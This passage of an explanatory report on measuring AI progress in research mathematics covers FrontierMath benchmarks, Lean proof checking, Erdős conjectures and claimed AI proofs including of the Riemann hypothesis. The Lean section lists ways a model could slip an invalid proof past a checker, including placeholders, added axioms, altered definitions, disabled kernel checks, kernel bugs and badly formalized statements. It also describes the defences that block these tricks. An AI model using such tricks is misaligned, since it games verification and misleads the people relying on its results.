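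Epoch withdrew two more problems in July because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One, which had been the pilot's example of a breakthrough, was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that passing the string through itself once can untie it. A program can run a proposed algorithm on many knots, but not on all of them.

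Deciding who solved a problem is also difficult. One problem in the pilot, classed as a major advance, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, called M₂₃. In August, Epoch marked it as solved by humans, although the team that solved it had used AI, because one team member thought it practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. A day later, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It recommends counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories.

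These changes make a simple count of solutions misleading. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* called a recent solution the benchmark's second. By mid-September, Epoch knew of several problems that people had solved by directing AI and would probably not have solved without it. Epoch publishes no percentage scores for individual models because it retires each problem once anyone solves it.

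The number of unsolved problems is also hard to interpret. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems, or 5 to 20 in a set of 50, have no solution that the verifier could accept, because the object either does not exist or is too large to check. A model that solved 30 of the 50 might therefore have solved every problem that can be solved. In September, Epoch withdrew a problem after losing confidence that a small enough counterexample existed. Litt notes in the editors' commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

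### How Lean checks a proof

Lean avoids the need for a separate verifier for each problem. A Lean file contains a precise statement and its proof. A proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², for example, might start with the case n = 0 and then show that if the formula holds for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. Most of those definitions and theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library.

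A model might try to get an invalid proof past the checker by leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs, adding the conjecture as an axiom, changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switching off the kernel's checks. FrontierMath Erdős uses a program called Comparator to block these methods. Comparator keeps its own copy of the statement, requires the submission to prove exactly that statement from Lean's three standard axioms, and repeats the whole check in a clean copy of Lean that the model cannot modify.

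Comparator cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and small conventions can change the meaning. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The claim that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n is then false, because the left side equals 1 when n is 0. A model could use such a convention to "disprove" a badly formalized conjecture.

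Resolving even a careful formal statement may settle only one reading of a question. An earlier AI system attempted formal versions of 353 Erdős problems and resolved nine statements. One problem concerned the density of a set, a measure of how common its members are. The system disproved the conjecture under one definition of density and proved it under another, but it remains open under a third. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October 2026, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

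### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, maintains a catalogue of 1,217 of them, of which 652 were open in August 2026. By then, AI systems had solved some of the others, but Bloom had criticised people for treating the catalogue as a benchmark. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure and required only small changes to well-known techniques.

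For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed difficult and interesting. Each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty and calls the choice personal and subjective. The statements of 50 conjectures came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the statements of the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

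The 68 conjectures are not fully independent. Three of them concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could be worth three points. Another seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers such as 1, 2, 5 and 7 in which no two pairs have the same sum.

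Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use Lean, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It scores a point only if it proves the conjecture or its negation.

In the first results, published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

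One of Astra's two successes was a proof of problem 126, which concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, up to a constant factor, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved this, and some of its later attempts gave stronger bounds, up to √n.

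The other success, on problem 74, was a disproof. The conjecture was about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. In the networks it covered, two colours are enough for any n points once a few links between them are removed. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still require infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removed links grew with n. Astra showed that three colours always suffice if that number grows slowly enough.

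OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch calculated Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, so most attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch then counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The correction is fair but imperfect, because Astra had planned its work using a display that overstated its remaining budget.

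### The price of a resolution

Two successes in 68 attempts at $300 each give an average cost of

$300 × 68 ÷ 2 = $10,200

per resolution. This may be a modest price for settling an important open problem, but two successes are too few for a precise estimate. If we treat the conjectures as a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, which would put the cost anywhere from $3,000 to over $80,000.

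The average is also misleading because another $10,000 would not necessarily buy another solution. Epoch made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings. These do not count towards the score, but they show how much the score depended on luck. The table lists every conjecture that Astra resolved in any attempt, including the official test.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
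|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, always for less than $300. If Epoch repeated the official test, it would probably spend another $20,000 and get the same two results. At this budget, Astra seems almost certain to resolve two of the conjectures and very unlikely to resolve most of the rest, so its 3% score should not be read as a 3% chance on each one.

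The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures Astra resolved. Of the 63 it never resolved, Epoch tried 56 between two and five times, for a total of 172 failures. Larger budgets helped, since three of the five resolved conjectures cost more than the official limit, but they did not guarantee success.

According to the benchmark's page for *FrontierMath Erdős*, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them outside Epoch's tests. No model Epoch had tested by then had training data from after June, so none could have learned the solutions, but later models might. Epoch can leave out the conjectures solved before a model's training data ends, but the remaining ones are likely to be harder. Astra's official score on the 51 still open in October would be zero.

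### What each method leaves out

A verifier that checks specific mathematical objects cannot check a general theorem. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis could satisfy the rules of FrontierMath: Open Problems, but a proof could not. A program can test a single counterexample, but a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

Such a verifier also cannot check some disproofs. Problem 1 in Bloom's list concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7. If N is the largest number in the set, N/2ⁿ is 8/16 = 0.5 for the first set and 7/16 ≈ 0.44 for the second. Erdős conjectured that this ratio never falls below some fixed positive number, but did not specify the number. No single set can refute the conjecture, because the fixed number might be smaller than that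 set's ratio. Astra had to prove that sets exist with ratios arbitrarily close to zero.

Lean can check a proof that no Hadamard matrix of some order exists, which a program that only tests matrices cannot do. Lean accepts a proof of either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The only unsolvable tasks in FrontierMath Erdős are those where Lean's axioms are too weak to prove either one.

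But someone first has to state the conjecture in Lean, using Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Besiroglu and colleagues decided against Lean for their benchmark partly because many areas of mathematics still lacked the necessary foundations. They also worried that models might exploit undiscovered bugs in Lean. Bloom's list avoids the first difficulty because Erdős mostly asked about whole numbers, networks and points in the plane, which are easy to define, but this means the benchmark covers a small part of mathematics.

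FrontierMath Erdős also gives no credit for partial progress. ProofCouncil's partial answer to the weighted-coin problem passed in First Proof, but a similar answer would score zero here. So would a proof that one of the conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Mathematicians would often consider such a result the final answer to a question, because any proof of the original conjecture would also prove the Collatz conjecture.

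### Proving and formalising

A model that fails on FrontierMath Erdős may have found no proof, or it may have found one and failed to write it in Lean. Writing a proof in Lean can be a far longer task than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was missing from Mathlib. For a proof like this, a $300 budget might well not cover the Lean version alone.

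OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, compared with 3% on the Erdős conjectures. Much of that gap must come from the difficulty of the problems, since the mathematicians who wrote the Tier 4 problems had already solved them. The rest may come from having to write proofs in Lean, but the scores do not show how much. Researchers could find out by having models write ordinary proofs first and giving them a separate budget to formalise any that experts accept, although this would require the human referees that Lean was meant to replace.

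Newer models are good at formalising when they have a proof to follow. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes Autoform-Hard, a test of 56 research-level formalisation tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 48. One task was a 2006 theorem by Agata Smoktunowicz whose published proof depends on three theorems that Lean's library lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra found a proof that did not need them. If models can often do this, low scores on the Erdős conjectures are due more to the mathematics than to Lean, at least for models this recent.

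Lean may also affect which conjectures a model can resolve. Bloom describes Astra's arguments for problems 74 and 126 as elementary, and its proof of problem 548 as surprisingly short. Models may be best at finding short, elementary proofs, but these are also the cheapest to formalise. A model that found a long proof based on advanced theory would be more likely to exhaust its budget before it finished formalising the proof.

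## What solved open problems show about insight

AI's most famous mathematical results came from outside benchmarks. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances that Erdős had studied since 1946. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. These results are strong evidence that AI systems can find proofs that experts had missed for decades, but weaker evidence of how often they do so. Mathematicians disagree about how new the ideas are.

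### Points exactly one unit apart

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid does better. Two grid points are √65 steps apart if they differ by 8 steps one way and 1 the other, or by 7 and 4, because

8² + 1² = 7² + 4² = 65.

Each point away from the edge then has 16 partners at that distance, which makes about 8n pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance one unit. The number of partners depends on the prime factors of 65, which are 5 and 13. Including 17 as well gives 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 and 32 partners. Each new prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of partners but requires a larger grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the exponent approaches 1 as n increases.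 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can exceed this growth rate, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

The conjecture is false. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, but n^1.014 eventually exceeds any bound whose exponent shrinks towards 1 as n grows.

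The model generalised Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. In this number system the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and such factors produce the extra partners. The model kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. An existing theorem by Golod and Shafarevich supplies an endless sequence of suitable systems.

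People gave the model little help. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof in one attempt. People then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the exposition. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) published a shorter version that they had checked, along with their individual opinions of it.

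*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a harness ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea, which suggests that the discovery was not a fluke of one model. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and if they asked for a counterexample, they revealed this to the model, when most experts had not realized it.

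### 372 results in one release

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted, according to Leech and colleagues. About 63% of the results are full solutions, and another 27% settle special cases. The success rate depends on what one counts:

| Counted as a success | Results | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9.3% |
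| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Most results came from a single prompt, so people probably contributed little to those beyond choosing the problems. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

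The best-known result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that this real part is always ½. The October proof shows that it is never above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would reduce that limit to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below x = 10²⁴, and the two limits there are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

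This proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long and has a Lean version. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to find it, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing. Human experts have also worked through the argument. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts this with other recent AI proofs.

The release also included solutions to many of the 17 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* that had been solved by 29 October. GPT-6 Astra had resolved five in Epoch AI's own attempts. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Anyone relying only on the official 3% score would have badly underestimated what AI systems were about to do.

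### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

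Alpöge's proof passed much stricter checks. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors. By 25 November there was a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length.

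People guided this proof much more than the others. Alpöge, a number theorist, worked with Claude for months and chose the general strategy. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, works by counting zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If every point of some set is a tenfold zero, the set has at most 100 points, which is a much better bound. But mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

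Alpöge says that Claude found a substitute by chaining theta lifts, an established construction in another part of number theory. To handle the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge recalls that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Tao's four shortcomings

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao expected AI tools to be able to do a reasonable share of research tasks fairly soon. But he saw four shortcomings in the evidence: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination. These affect the three results to different degrees.

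In January, Tao (2026) praised a project that avoided reporting bias by recording both failures and successes on Erdős problems. The project found a success rate of only one or two percent, which still meant about 6 to 12 solutions because more than 600 problems were open. In April, Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

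The October release is the best of the three in this respect, because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, presumably on different problems, so a known rate on one list does not carry over to another. For the unit distance result, OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The Riemann proof is a single success, and nobody knows how many mathematicians have spent months working with a model on another famous problem without making progress.

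Reporting bias matters more for some conclusions than for others. One valid proof by an AI system is enough to show that AI systems can solve an important open problem, however many failures preceded it, because a model won't find a long proof by random guessing. But if a mathematician wants to know whether a model is likely to help with their own problem, the failures matter as much as the successes.

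Costs are also uncertain. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 problems cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result with failures included. After the unit distance proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, which is more informative than the cost of one successful run.

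Human guidance played the largest role in the Riemann proof, so that proof is evidence of what a model and an expert can do together. It does not show that Claude could have found the proof from a one-line prompt. For what a model can do after someone gives it a problem, the evidence is the unit distance proof and most of the October results.

Contamination is harder to assess. A model cannot have copied a published solution to an open problem, but *FrontierMath Erdős* describes contamination as a spectrum, from reciting a known solution to combining known techniques in new ways. The unit distance proof used towers of number systems that specialists had already used to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author had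 not known of that work, but the model had probably seen it in training.

### Known techniques or new ideas?

In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. Bloom took much the same view in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, though he added that AI often used those techniques in creative and unexpected ways. He compared mathematics to a spiky shape, because specialists have pushed far out in many directions and left gaps between the spikes. He thought AI was good at filling the gaps, but considered it an open question whether AI could push beyond the spikes.

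Bloom suggests asking whether a solution's methods are new or combine existing ideas, whether they help solve other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand the area or are tricks with a single use.

The evidence of insight in the unit distance proof is mixed. Its ingredients were known, except for letting the number system grow without limit, which Alon and colleagues call novel. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems within days. However, Sawin sees serious obstacles to using the method on two of the closest problems, which concern unit distances in three dimensions and the number of different distances. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" on whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about the problem. It revealed how much number theory has to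 offer geometry, but it provided no powerful new geometric tools.

The construction was harder to find than the list of ingredients suggests. Sawin points out that the obvious generalisation keeps one number system fixed and uses more and more of its points. Every choice of system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there was no sign that trying a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. Tsimerman had also thought of letting their size grow, but this seemed daunting and such attempts often fail.

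According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Wood thinks that a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample with a similar amount of effort, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a team. On this view, the model's advantage came from its breadth and from trying an unpromising approach. Arul Shankar gave the model more credit, writing that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

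The model's use of towers of number systems is enough to count as creative insight in the sense used here, because the problem mentions only points and distances and nobody had taught the model to solve it that way. It is also recombination, which Boden calls combinational creativity.

### How many hints would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to make the dispute less vague. We could measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is about

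2ᵏ + t.

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible lists. A proof that needs 10 bits of hints has 1,024 possible lists, and one that needs 30 bits has over a billion.

The first hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample. This takes one bit to state, because the only options are to prove the conjecture or disprove it. But an expert who is confident that the conjecture is true, and gives a counterexample only a 1 in 64 chance, learns log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Further hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use larger and larger number systems while limiting the size of the primes.

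Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof of a closely related conjecture would need a much longer one. He calls this wild speculation, and nobody has measured either list. But the idea is useful because it lets us ask how much searching a proof required instead of whether it is "really" new.

It also helps explain why Alpöge's guidance matters so much. If an expert's advice settles 20 yes-or-no choices correctly, the model avoids searching about a million combinations. To judge Claude's share of the Riemann proof, we would need to know which choices Alpöge made.

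### Forecasts and what followed

Dan Romik, who edits Epoch's open-problem benchmark with Bloom and Litt, predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but expected any breakthrough proofs to be fairly short and most to be counterexamples or rare objects. That expectation was reasonable in mid-2026. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that AI reportedly disproved that year. One disproof is allegedly invalid because the system used a mathematical object that the conjecture excludes.

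The first part of Romik's forecast came true within months, but the second part failed almost as quickly. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results. The quasi-Riemann proof is long, and both it and the proof of the full hypothesis establish general theorems. Gowers was more accurate in May, betting that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

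The view that AI only applies known techniques is harder to test. The quasi-Riemann paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality, "nothing much". They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full hypothesis. Both judgements can be right, because a modest change to known methods can have consequences that no expert expected.

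The result does better on Bloom's question about solving other problems. Four other papers in the release cite it, and other researchers have already followed it up. Alpöge also recognised Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in another of OpenAI's arguments, so OpenAI's work may have contributed to the Riemann proof.

Experts have only begun to study the ideas in the Riemann proof. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. This suggests an enormous synthesis of existing work, but the use of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros may turn out to be a new method. Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Hundreds of mathematicians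 attended the number theorist Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests this might be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move in a 2016 game of Go that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The comparison may fit the achievement, but it is too early to say whether it fits the ideas. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid without anyone learning why it works. Litt argues that one can judge only in retrospect whether a solution did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power, and Bloom thinks a result's importance may take decades to emerge.

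### Who chooses the question?

People posed all of these problems. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős raised the unit distance problem in 1946. OpenAI gave its model a list of about 4,000 problems. Litt contrasts this with how mathematicians usually work, choosing a few questions out of curiosity and trying to understand them deeply. Lauren Williams made a similar point to The Washington Post, using the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth. A mathematician could likewise ask for the sum of the first million primes that end in 7. The question is precise and has an answer, but probably nobody would learn anything from it.

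Solved problems don't test whether the solver can judge which questions are worth asking, but this matters less with human mathematicians. Tao argues that the goals of mathematics have historically advanced together, so progress on one was a usable proxy for progress on the others. Someone who solved a great problem had usually also learned to judge which questions were worth asking. If developers train AI systems mainly to solve problems, the two abilities may no longer develop together, and solving a problem will then be poor evidence of that judgment.

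Finding the right lemma is a partial exception, because a long proof needs intermediate results that the solver has to think of. But the solver can judge which lemmas are useful by whether they help prove the final theorem. A solved problem does not show whether the solver could have recognised an important statement without such a target. The choice of lemmas also gets no separate credit, and in the Riemann proof Alpöge made some of the choices about what to aim for.

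None of this shows that AI systems are bad at asking questions. Gowers expects them to become good at it soon, as well as at building theories and formulating definitions. Plus Maths (2026) reports that Tsimerman, who is moving to Google DeepMind, expects that within a few years superhuman AI will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

Finding good problems may also become a more important ability. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that AI is using up the supply of good open problems faster than mathematicians can renew it. He adds that even a rumour of what someone is working on can now set off a rush to solve the problem with AI, which discourages people from sharing promising questions. Researchers could test problem finding by having mathematicians rate conjectures without knowing whether a person or an AI system proposed them, but it can take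 decades to learn whether a conjecture was worth posing.
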